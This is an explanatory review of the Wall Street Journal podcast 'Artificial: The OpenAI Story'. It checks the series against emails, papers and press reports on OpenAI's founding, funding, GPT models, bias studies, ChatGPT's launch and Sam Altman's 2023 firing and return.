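# Artificial: The OpenAI Story, the Wall Street Journal's podcast series

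## How the series was made, and its account of OpenAI's founding

*Artificial: The OpenAI Story* is a four-part audio documentary about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal and Spotify released it in the feed of *The Journal*, their daily business news podcast. Kate Linebaugh, who hosts *The Journal*, narrates the series. A trailer came out on 29 November 2023, and the episodes, each about half an hour long, followed on 3 and 10 December and 7 and 14 January 2024. Because the episodes were easy to lose among the daily ones, the Swedish site Nyemissioner collected them in a Spotify playlist.

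Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a small group of engineers started OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do most jobs at least as well as a human. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm to take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the organisation and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within a week.

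Definitions of AGI vary, even within the series. The trailer, *Introducing*, defines it as "an AI that could do most jobs better than a human could". This is close to OpenAI's own definition, which Brockman and Sutskever gave in a 2019 post on Brockman's blog as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the second episode, Linebaugh defines AGI more loosely, as a machine at least as smart as a human.

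Linebaugh also lists there the three commitments from 2015 against which the series measures OpenAI: to share its research, to build safe AGI, and to work for the good of the world rather than shareholders. Before the story begins, listeners hear the claim in the trailer that OpenAI's leaders "would compromise nearly every one of their founding ideals". OpenAI rejects this and told the producers that neither its mission nor its guiding principles had changed.

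### Timing and makers

Work on the series began before the crisis that ends it. In the second episode, Linebaugh says the team interviewed Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's first donors, "back in September". That was at least six weeks before the board fired Altman, and the trailer came out about a week after he returned. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the producers set out to tell how an idealistic nonprofit turned into a commercial company, and that the firing later became the ending. The four-week break after the second episode is consistent with the team still reporting the last part.

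The order of events affects how far to trust different parts of the series. Hoffman spoke without knowing what the board would do, so hindsight cannot have influenced his memories. Linebaugh, however, clearly knows how the story turns out when she says in her narration that the corporate structure of 2019 "would have big implications for the company just a few years later".

In the spoken credits of the second episode, Linebaugh names Laura Morris as its producer, with help from Annie Minoff, and Maria Byrne as the series editor. Podchaser's automatic transcript, which is unreliable for names (it spells Linebaugh "Limebaugh"), lists Matthew Wolf as fact checker and "Arvin Narina" as an outside consultant. The consultant is probably Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI.

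Deepa Seetharaman, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, reporters who covered OpenAI for the newspaper, appear in the series. The credits include thanks to Karen Hao, who later gave an interview about *Empire of AI*, her book on the company, in Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025).

### Episode one, "The Dream"

The first episode runs 33 minutes. According to the description in The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* (2023), it covers a 2015 dinner where a group of "Silicon Valley heavy-hitters" decided it was time to build a super-intelligent AI, the nonprofit lab they founded to attempt it, and the struggles of the early employees.

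The dinner took place at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe, attended and speaks in the episode. He dates the dinner to August 2015 in his written account and describes OpenAI at that point as just an idea. He recalls that everyone came with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI". Brockman and Altman then began to recruit a team.

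Emails made public after the series came out support Brockman's memory and place the lab's origin some months earlier. Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, collects messages from the court case and OpenAI's website. Its compiler reports checking each one against the original. The selection is not neutral, since both sides had a case to win, but the dates are still informative.

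On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what people earn at a successful start-up.

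By 24 June he had a fuller plan, with a first team of seven to ten people and a governing group of five. For the group he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" wherever that was not obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Two of the guests had therefore settled the main lines of the project before the dinner, which looks more like an early recruiting event than the place where the idea began.

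The rival they had in mind was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched publicly, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding staff, who were first offered $175,000, each got another $100,000 the day after the launch.

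Musk worried about more than hiring, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. A reader quotes that interview in the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*.

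### What the founders promised

The founding announcement fully supports the third of the series' principles. OpenAI (2015) aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". The founders committed to less openness than Linebaugh's summary suggests. They would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. They also expected to work with companies to "research and deploy new technologies".

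The word "safety" does not occur in OpenAI's founding announcement, but early copies contain "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Someone may have just been tidying an awkward phrase, but the edit removed the only form of the word "safe" in the document.

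The founders were more explicit in private. Altman's June 2015 plan contained the line "safety should be a first-class requirement". The second principle is therefore genuine, but the evidence for it comes more from the founders' letters and Brockman's recollection than from anything OpenAI promised the public at its launch.

The founders privately meant less by openness than outsiders could have assumed. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded a message from a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, arguing that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Sutskever replied by analysing the case that worried such critics, a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If that could happen, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help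 an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as the lab got closer to its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI. Sharing all the science was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, he added, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied with only the word "Yup".

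This weakens the part of the trailer's charge about openness. The founders gave up a practice they had always regarded as temporary. It is fair to criticise them for letting a broader impression stand, but they have a partial defence. When a fact checker at *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach for the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

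### Early struggles and Musk's exit

According to the announcement, donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned on $100 million, but Musk told them that would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

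Hagey says in an interview on Audioboom that the lab began work in January 2016 in Brockman's apartment. That February, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI "because we lack key ideas", and that the field was doing badly with language. At the start of the second episode, Linebaugh describes OpenAI in 2017 as a struggling company that had not got very far.

Sutskever was much more hopeful at the time. In July 2017 he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and in August an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. But he worried about hardware. The lab had 55 people and 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might eventually require up to $10 billion of equipment, far more than the donors were giving.

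Musk's departure followed from that shortage. In the series, its main consequence is financial. Linebaugh says that when Musk left in 2018, he "took his checkbook with him". Documents OpenAI has published since then also describe a fight over control. According to a December 2024 timeline (OpenAI, 2024), Musk and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company. Musk then asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and in September he had such a company registered.

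On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would provide no more funding until they firmly committed to staying. He then proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he said the lab was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and on 20 February he said goodbye to the staff.

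OpenAI published all this as a defendant, and Musk's account differs. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes a court filing in which his lawyers argue that he insisted on an essentially philanthropic organisation while his co-founders hid their plans from him. The fuller notes of the call in question weaken that argument, because they show him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a corporation. But the same post includes Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which are awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

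Two details in the series need correcting. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld his money in the middle of the 2017 talks, before he left, and Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. Hoffman remembers the call for help as coming after Musk's exit. Linebaugh presents the for-profit idea as Altman's answer to the gap Musk left, though she adds that it had been around for a while. Musk himself had questioned the nonprofit form three weeks before the launch, when he suggested to Altman "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). The third founding principle, which Musk's departure supposedly endangered, was therefore in doubt from the beginning, and he was among the first to question it.

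### Safety as a reason to build

The series presents safety as a motive for founding OpenAI. Altman's May 2015 email gives the basic reasoning, which is that nobody can prevent AI, whoever builds it first will have great influence over what follows, and people who care about the outcome should therefore try to be first. The weakness in this argument is that a new competitor also speeds up the race it hopes to win. One reader of the emails on LessWrong argues that the founders joined an arms race in order to steer it and left the world worse off. Nobody can know what would have happened if DeepMind had had no such challenger, but the founders knew of the danger. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "[i]t doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that the lab was not willing to destroy the world in a close race to the finish.

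Altman told Musk on 20 November 2015 that the new nonprofit's bylaws would require staff to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. At that point he planned a board of Musk, Sutskever and himself, with two outsiders to be added later.

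## Episodes two and three: language models, Microsoft's money and ChatGPT

The second episode, "Selling Out", starts with the college thesis of Melanie Subbiah, who later worked at OpenAI. In 2016 she wanted to build an AI that could write short stories. She made a language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, and gave it about 100,000 five-sentence stories. When she typed a first line, the program wrote the rest. For some reason its characters kept getting nervous and buying cars. Subbiah reads out one story she considers good, in which Tyrone is described three times as nervous about his restaurant job and goes to the store for a new car.

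Within a few years OpenAI had a language model that could write poems and simple software. Most of the episode is about how the lab developed the model and found the money.

### Predicting the next word

Linebaugh describes the method as "guessing the next word", which is close to right. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-2, give the mathematics. They treat a text x as a sequence of symbols, s₁ to sₙ, and write its probability as a product:

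p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one symbol given everything before it. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probabilities to text that people wrote. To write something new, the program picks a likely symbol, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 symbols includes fragments of words, but thinking of the symbols as words does no harm here.

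OpenAI's own story begins in 2017 with Alec Radford, an early employee, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model could produce fake reviews that sounded slightly off, such as "A must watch for any man who loved chess". It could also distinguish praise from complaint, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Brockman, in a clip from a TED talk, describes this as the first time the lab saw meaning emerge from a process that dealt only with the form of language. Keeping track of a review's mood helps a program guess what comes next, because someone who has started complaining about a hammock will probably go on complaining.

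Linebaugh goes too far when she says the model had "extrapolated a higher-level concept, good versus bad". *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford's paper on the experiment, reports that the model clearly beat earlier systems at judging sentences from film and product reviews, and that the product reviews almost certainly overlapped with its training data. On two other tests, one of which also involved telling positive opinions from negative ones, it was not noticeably better than similar methods. The model had learned a lot about reviews, but it's much less clear that it had learned about good and bad in general.

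It persuaded OpenAI to try something bigger. Google researchers had just published a new design, the transformer. Rivlin (2025), in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”*, an extract from the book *AI Valley*, describes it as a way of weighing words by importance and using the context to predict the next one. Rivlin also quotes an OpenAI scientist who made more progress in two weeks with transformers than in the previous two years. The lab trained its first transformer on 7,000 self-published novels, mostly adventure, fantasy and romance. The model could then choose the right ending for a short story and answer some reading questions meant for middle-school pupils.

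GPT-2 followed in 2019. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Linebaugh says OpenAI trained it on "the text of 45 million websites", which is wrong. Radford and colleagues collected 45 million links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had rated well. Many links can lead to one website, and the researchers had slightly over 8 million documents after they removed duplicates and cleaned the text. The mistake doesn't affect the point, which is that GPT-2 learned from far more varied text than a shelf of novels.

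The paper also has better evidence for the episode's claim that "bigger was better" than the samples Linebaugh plays. OpenAI built four versions of the model and tested each on predicting the last word of passages where a reader needs a good deal of earlier text to guess it. The smallest, with 117 million parameters, got 46% right, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, got 63%. None of the four had learned all it could from the data. Radford and colleagues report that performance across tasks improved "in a log-linear fashion", which means roughly that each doubling in size brings a similar gain. A lab that wants steady progress on those terms has to keep multiplying the size of its models, which raises its costs.

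Subbiah and another researcher, Ben Mann, joined OpenAI after being impressed by GPT-2. Both worked on GPT-3, which learned from a large part of the web, a collection of online books and all of English Wikipedia. Training took months, and the team could not know how the model would turn out until the end. GPT-3 answered as slowly as a page loading over dial-up, but it could handle trivia questions, write simple apps and come up with a decent recipe for breakfast burritos. Subbiah, who was still thinking of her nervous car buyers, says it exceeded her expectations.

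### The model OpenAI held back

Linebaugh says that OpenAI published its findings on GPT-2 and that other researchers noticed. She doesn't mention that the lab at first refused to release the full model. OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the post that introduced GPT-2, gives "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason and calls the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. The lab then released the model in stages.

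This is a serious omission in a series about openness and safety. Linebaugh presents both as principles that the Microsoft deal put at risk. But with GPT-2, OpenAI gave up some openness for safety before it signed that deal, much as Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that it should. A sceptic could reply that the lab was already talking to Microsoft and had commercial reasons to keep its best work to itself. OpenAI later released the model, which counts against that reading but doesn't rule it out.

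### What was wrong with GPT-3

People might use GPT-3 to produce disinformation, and it sometimes gave answers that sounded convincing but were false. It could also write racist and sexist text. Subbiah helped test whether the model linked certain professions with "he" or "she", and says the team found that it "definitely is biased". The team reported these problems in its paper on the model.

One of Linebaugh's examples comes from an unnamed academic who studies religious beliefs. He gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a mosque", and it continued with one man telling the other that he looked more like a terrorist. When he wrote about two Christians walking into a church, the model described an ordinary Sunday morning when everyone was really happy.

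A pair of samples proves little, because the same prompt can produce a different story each time, and these two prompts differ in the building as well as the religion. Abid, Farooqi and Zou studied the question more systematically in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021). According to *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), they used the opening "Two Xs walked into a", a common set-up for jokes, and changed only the name of the religious group. GPT-3's continuations were mostly violent only when the sentence named Muslims, so the academic's anecdote was a fair picture of how the model behaved.

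Linebaugh blames the data, which came mostly from the internet and had "a lot of human biases baked into it". That explains where the bias came from, but developers can also change a model's behaviour after the initial training. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the experiment on InstructGPT, a later version that OpenAI had adjusted to reduce biased and toxic output. They found few violent continuations and only a weak bias against Muslims. However, the adjustment worked less well when the religion was only implied. Violent continuations became several times more frequent when the researchers replaced the names of the religions with common first names associated with them.

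### Paying for it

Linebaugh moves from GPT-3's flaws to "another problem to solve", which was money. The order is a little misleading. Musk had left in 2018 and Microsoft signed its deal in the summer of 2019, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3, which Microsoft's money helped to build, until 2020.

After Musk's exit, Altman called Reid Hoffman, who had initially pledged $10 million. Hoffman says he told Altman he was "more than happy" to put in about $50 million, which Linebaugh calls a donation. But in Rivlin's account, Hoffman committed another $10 million when Musk left and later led the first round of investment in OpenAI's new for-profit arm with "another big check". Both accounts may be correct if Hoffman's figure covers both payments, but then part of the money was an investment on which he could earn a return.

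The difference matters because Hoffman also joined the nonprofit board, whose job was to hold Altman to the mission. He remembers Altman introducing him at a staff meeting and asking, without warning, what he would do if Altman did his job badly, for example by not taking AI responsibly enough. Hoffman said he would help. Altman pressed him, and Hoffman said, "I'd fire you." Altman was delighted, because he wanted the staff to know that the board would hold him accountable. It is the best scene in the episode, given that the board fired Altman in 2023. But on Rivlin's account, Hoffman later led a round of investment in the company at Altman's request.

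Even $50 million was far too little for OpenAI, which said it needed billions, mostly for computing power. Deepa Seetharaman explains that few donors will give that much. Rivlin adds that staff were expensive too, since top researchers could command $1 million a year or more. Altman considered government funding and a new cryptocurrency before he settled on the for-profit arm. In a podcast clip, he calls this mixture of investors' money and nonprofit control a "strange intermediate" that would provide some of the benefits of capitalism, "but not too much".

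Linebaugh contrasts this with the founders' promise to work without needing a financial return, and says the new structure let OpenAI seek investors who wanted one. Altman declined to comment for the episode. OpenAI replied that its principles had not changed. That is easier to accept about its mission than about its promise on money, because a company that needs billions from investors is under some pressure to earn a return, whatever its long-term aim.

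OpenAI had a better defence, which the episode leaves out. Investors in the first round could make no more than 100 times what they put in. According to Rivlin, their agreements also carried a warning at the top that the principles in OpenAI's charter took precedence over any duty to make a profit. Listeners should have heard about both, because they show how the lab tried to limit the influence of money. But the cap was so high that someone who invested $10 million could still collect $1 billion, and Rivlin remarks that only a venture capitalist would call that a cap. The warning was probably the more important protection, and it depended on a board willing to enforce it.

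### The Microsoft deal and the departures

In the summer of 2018 Altman ran into Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in a stairwell at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, and pitched OpenAI to him. Talks picked up that winter. Mann helped prepare demonstrations to convince Microsoft's executives, as he puts it, "that we were worth a billion dollars". The team showed them programming, creative writing, translation and some mathematics, which did not work very well yet.

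Mann was trying to win Microsoft as a customer, but he says the prospect of a deal felt "kind of scary" because a large company's incentives are not necessarily those of a small one. He and his colleagues wanted Microsoft to understand how hard it would be to put the technology to use. Seetharaman reports that a number of executives, engineers and researchers feared Microsoft would sell products before anyone had done enough safety testing. Microsoft declined to comment.

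Microsoft and OpenAI announced their agreement in the summer of 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion and get the sole right to license OpenAI's technology for future products, and OpenAI would get access to the computing power it needed. Linebaugh says a lab founded as the nonprofit alternative to big tech was now "in bed with" one of the biggest tech companies in the world.

Around the end of 2020, 11 employees left. Seetharaman calls it a "great schism" and says they included many of the architects of OpenAI's technology. The GPT-2 paper supports this, since one of its six authors, Dario Amodei, was among those who left. Some of them, including Amodei and Mann, founded a rival company, Anthropic, and Amodei became its chief executive.

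Linebaugh says the changes had become "all too much" for people who had worried about the deal from the start. This is plausible, but the episode offers little evidence for it. More than a year passed between the deal and the departures, and Mann spent part of that time building GPT-3. He is the only one of the group who speaks at length, and by the time of the interview he worked for a competitor whose reputation rested partly on taking safety more seriously than OpenAI. His memories of unease may be accurate, but they cannot show why ten other people resigned.

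### Episode three, "ChatGPT"

The third episode opens with Eric Davis, who used ChatGPT to say goodbye to his dead mother. The scene shows how quickly people found uses for the chatbot unrelated to office work.

The Wall Street Journal's description of the episode says OpenAI launched ChatGPT with "low expectations and little fanfare". A press account quoted by Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, also points to low expectations. Some employees bet on how many people would use the tool in the first week after its launch on 30 November 2022. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Soon afterwards, the presenter of the WNYC radio interview *What Is ChatGPT And Why Is Everyone Talking About It?* mentioned product designers, people generating film scripts, and students whose essays got past plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT had 100 million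 users by the end of January 2023, according to The Conversation's *Three AI experts on how access to ChatGPT-style tech is about to* (2023).

The conflict between safety and commerce is less simple than the title "Selling Out" suggests. If almost nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit, the company can hardly have released it as a calculated attempt to get rich. The commercial push came afterwards. In its description, the newspaper calls the chatbot's success OpenAI's "first shot to make big money" and says the company "moved quickly to cash in", even as critics pointed to "very real problems" with the product.

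One of those problems was accuracy, because a language model learns to produce likely text, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one. The convincing errors that Linebaugh had described in GPT-3 were now reaching a mass audience. Introducing a podcast discussion of a case in which AI had made up a damaging story, The New Republic said it was "not altogether clear" whether such programs would improve with time.

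Another complaint was about copyright. The episode's notes link to a Wall Street Journal article about the growing outcry over who controls the internet's content, and by then the dispute had reached the courts. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI, claiming that it had trained its models on her memoir, *The Bedwetter*, without permission and had probably taken the text from a "shadow library" of pirated books. ChatGPT could summarise every part of the memoir, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that it might have learned the contents from reviews and online discussion. The second episode doesn't discuss copyright, and Linebaugh jokes about the 7,000 novels without asking whether their authors had agreed.

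### Safety as testing and as harm to users

In "Selling Out", the employees' main fear is that a company in a hurry will not test its products enough. ChatGPT's launch is a reasonable test of this fear, although the company was OpenAI rather than Microsoft. According to the account that Willison quotes, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened. This suggests that not all the safety staff took part in the decision to release the chatbot, though it may still have been tested. The low expectations for ChatGPT may help to explain this, since what OpenAI called a "low-key research preview" would not seem to need as much care as a major product.

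The complaints about bias, falsehoods and copyright are about harm that people could already see, and here too there is some evidence that bias got worse. Hemmatian and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, and found a bias against Muslims many times stronger than in InstructGPT, however they worded the prompt. They concluded that continued development had undone some of OpenAI's earlier correction.

In 2015, the founders worried about machines far more capable than people, a concern that neither of these ideas of safety quite captures. In the second episode, that concern remains mainly in the phrase "safe AGI". But the question of whether OpenAI had released ChatGPT responsibly did reach its board. The Wall Street Journal reports in the final episode that Helen Toner, a member of the nonprofit board, had co-written a paper that raised it.

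## Episode four: why Altman was fired and how he returned

The final episode, "Behind Sam Altman's Firing", came out eight weeks after the board dismissed him. Seetharaman, Hagey and Jin tell most of the story, based on conversations with dozens of people, including current and former employees, investors and friends of Altman's. Only two of them speak on the recording: Vinod Khosla, an investor, and Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman. Altman, Musk and Sutskever appear only in clips from other events. Toner had already talked to the newspaper in December, for an article that Kanebridge News republished as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

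### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula One Grand Prix. He joined a video call from his hotel room and saw four board members. Sutskever told him he was fired and that a statement would follow, but barely explained why. Within minutes Altman lost access to his laptop. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a syndicated New York Times report, adds that Altman had expected to meet only Sutskever, and that the directors had held a secret 15-minute call the afternoon before.

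OpenAI (2023) published the board's statement the same day. The directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered their work, and that they no longer had confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Microsoft heard about the firing a few minutes before everyone else. Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, had put in $50 million and got no warning.

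The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came from OpenAI, and the independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The three independents were not a majority, so the dismissal depended on Sutskever. The board also removed Brockman as a director but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned that day, and three researchers followed him: director of research Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Madry led a team that evaluated the risks of AI, so the dispute did not simply divide OpenAI's safety staff from its commercial staff.

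After that the directors went quiet. Hagey calls it a mistake to accuse Altman publicly without an example, "regardless of whether they had the goods or not". When employees asked at a staff meeting whether they would ever learn what he had done, Sutskever said they wouldn't. Outsiders started guessing, and Musk guessed that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had already tried to rule out some explanations in a Saturday memo to staff, which said the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices (Fortune, 2023). But Lightcap also wrote that the decision had surprised him and that managers were still trying to understand it, so he may not have known all the directors' reasons.

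Many employees posted heart emojis in support of Altman. Hagey gives two explanations. They found him inspiring and enjoyed building what they considered one of the most important products in the history of technology. They were also "about to become very rich", because a tender offer, an arranged sale of employees' shares to investors, was under way. The firing froze the sale, which would have valued OpenAI at almost $90 billion, or $86 billion according to Fortune (2023). Altman's return would satisfy both motives, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

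On Sunday the board made Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Staff responded with middle-finger emojis on the company's internal chat. Linebaugh presents Shear as the board's answer to Altman's departure and never mentions Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the directors had appointed to the same post on Friday. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, called her time in charge a "blink-and-you-missed-it" affair, but her appointment shows that the board had planned for continuity and turned to an outsider only when that plan failed. Murati already ran research, product and safety, and the directors called her "exceptionally qualified".

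Altman and Brockman then announced that they were going to Microsoft, which offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. About 500 employees sent the board a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. OpenAI says that more than 95% of its 770 employees eventually signed. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, but it also made signing less risky, because nobody who left would be out of work. Enough employees signed to empty the company, but it is harder to say how many would have left.

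One of the signatures was Sutskever's. Employees had bombarded him with messages, and late on Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, came up to him in OpenAI's lobby, crying, and begged him to reconsider. Sutskever had conducted the couple's wedding in the company's offices. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Hagey says his reversal "suggested that the board really wasn't right". Most people probably took it that way, though in the words Linebaugh reports, Sutskever did not withdraw anything he had told the board about Altman.

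On Tuesday evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting seat. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not regain their board seats, and the settlement included an independent review of the firing. Asked who won, Hagey says Altman did, because "he just unfired himself". In a podcast clip from December, Altman calls the experience "a blessing in disguise", though a painful one, and says it taught him empathy.

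### What had gone wrong between Altman and the board

Seetharaman's sources compared the directors' loss of trust in Altman to a series of paper cuts. None was fatal, but after 25 of them, she says, "this kind of hurts". One of the incidents involved an academic paper.

Toner had co-written *Decoding Intentions* for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked. It is about how governments and companies can make others believe what they say about AI. Promises that cost nothing to break are poor evidence, so the paper recommends "costly signals", for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. Toner and her co-authors distinguish four kinds:

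- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with licensing rules or large investments in testing.
- Installment costs fall in the future, for example through continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time.

Two of the three case studies, on military AI and on governments' promises about democratic values, have little to do with OpenAI. The third compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document on the risks of its GPT-4 model, but Toner and her co-authors argue that the earlier release of ChatGPT overshadowed it. ChatGPT had set off a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies", which rushed out their own products to keep up. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, and so avoided "stoking the flames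 of AI hype". Toner and her co-authors thought Anthropic's commitment to safety was more believable because it gave up possible revenue by waiting. They partly excused OpenAI because ChatGPT ran on a model that customers were already using widely, which was presumably why the company saw no need for such detailed testing.

Seetharaman is therefore right that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, though a listener might think it was mainly about the two companies. Altman told Toner it was inappropriate for a director to criticise the company like this. In an email quoted by Futurism, he complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation and that "[a]ny amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Many chief executives would have felt the same. Toner told the board she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things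 better.

Altman's next move damaged him. Seetharaman says Altman went to the other directors one by one to get Toner removed. According to Linebaugh, he made it sound as if one of the independent directors agreed with him, but the directors compared notes and discovered that this was false. Linebaugh states this as fact, while the December article more carefully reports that the directors "concluded" that Altman had left a misleading impression of a colleague's view. The article attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

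The New Yorker had a similar account, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* traces to a source familiar with the events. A person who knew Altman's thinking told the magazine that he admitted to having been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. Altman's side was public weeks before the episode came out, and the episode should have included it, particularly as OpenAI refused to make him available for an interview.

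Sutskever had a separate grievance. Altman had apparently told him that he, Sutskever, would set the company's research direction, then promoted another researcher to a role that implied the same responsibility. In the autumn Sutskever brought the board a list of about 20 incidents in which, he said, Altman had misled executives. Linebaugh says the reporters don't know exactly what was on it. Sutskever and the independent directors then talked privately for weeks, although the New York Times report says the four had discussed Altman behind his back for months.

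During those weeks a group of senior executives brought the board a second list of complaints, saying that Altman was pitting people against each other and that it was getting hard to work at OpenAI. As Seetharaman understands it, Sutskever said that Altman should go only after this. If the executives acted independently of Sutskever, their complaint is the strongest evidence in the episode, because they worked with Altman every day and had no quarrel over Toner's paper. But the reporters name none of them. Sutskever's lawyer also told the producers that some accounts of Sutskever's actions were inaccurate. Linebaugh doesn't say which accounts the lawyer meant, so the objection could concern the list of 20 incidents or something as minor as the scene in the lobby.

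OpenAI replied that its senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and that this support "underscores that he is an effective CEO". Linebaugh never asks how this fits with the executives' list, though some of the same people may have been behind both the list and the request. An executive could have found Altman divisive in October and still preferred his return to the company's collapse in November.

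The remaining evidence comes from Altman's earlier jobs. Jin reports that partners at Y Combinator thought Altman was an absent leader who promoted himself ahead of the organisation, and that they pushed him to resign. At Loopt, his first start-up, employees twice urged the board to fire him and called his conduct deceptive and chaotic. Altman says he recalls no complaints at Loopt beyond the annual CEO review, and describes himself as a better leader than manager. Linebaugh treats all this as one pattern, but only the Loopt complaints closely resemble those at OpenAI, since being away too much is a different fault from misleading people.

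### What Toner would and wouldn't say

In its description of the episode, The Wall Street Journal advertises "an exclusive interview with one of the people who fired him". Toner says she joined the board in 2021, when a departing director nominated her, and that much of its work was routine, such as finances and pay. She then declines to discuss Altman's relationship with the board, or whether she had told her fellow directors about the paper. She answers "Pass" when Linebaugh asks whether anyone was concerned that OpenAI was on the verge of AGI.

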